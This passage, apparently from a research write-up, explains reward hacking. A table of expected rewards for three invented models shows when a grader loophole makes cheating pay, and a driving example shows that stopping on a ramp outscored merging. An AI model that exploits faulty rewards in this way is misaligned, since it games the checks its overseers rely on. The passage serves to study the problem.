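With a loophole, the effect depends on how much the cheat pays and how reliably the model can carry it out. Suppose a grader gives 1 for solving a task and also gives 1 for a certain cheat. For three invented models, the expected rewards might be:

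| Model | Honest attempt | Attempted cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Stronger | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Strongest | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The weak model gets more reward by trying to solve the task, because it can rarely carry out the cheat. This is why some of the planted triggers did not affect weaker models. The stronger model gets more reward by cheating, so training will push it to cheat. The strongest model can solve the task so reliably that cheating no longer increases its reward, although the problem would return on tasks it solves less reliably.

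A more skilled model still has an incentive to cheat if the faulty reward is higher for cheating than for the intended outcome. Stopping on the ramp gave a higher average speed than merging, so even a perfect driver would have received more reward by stopping.
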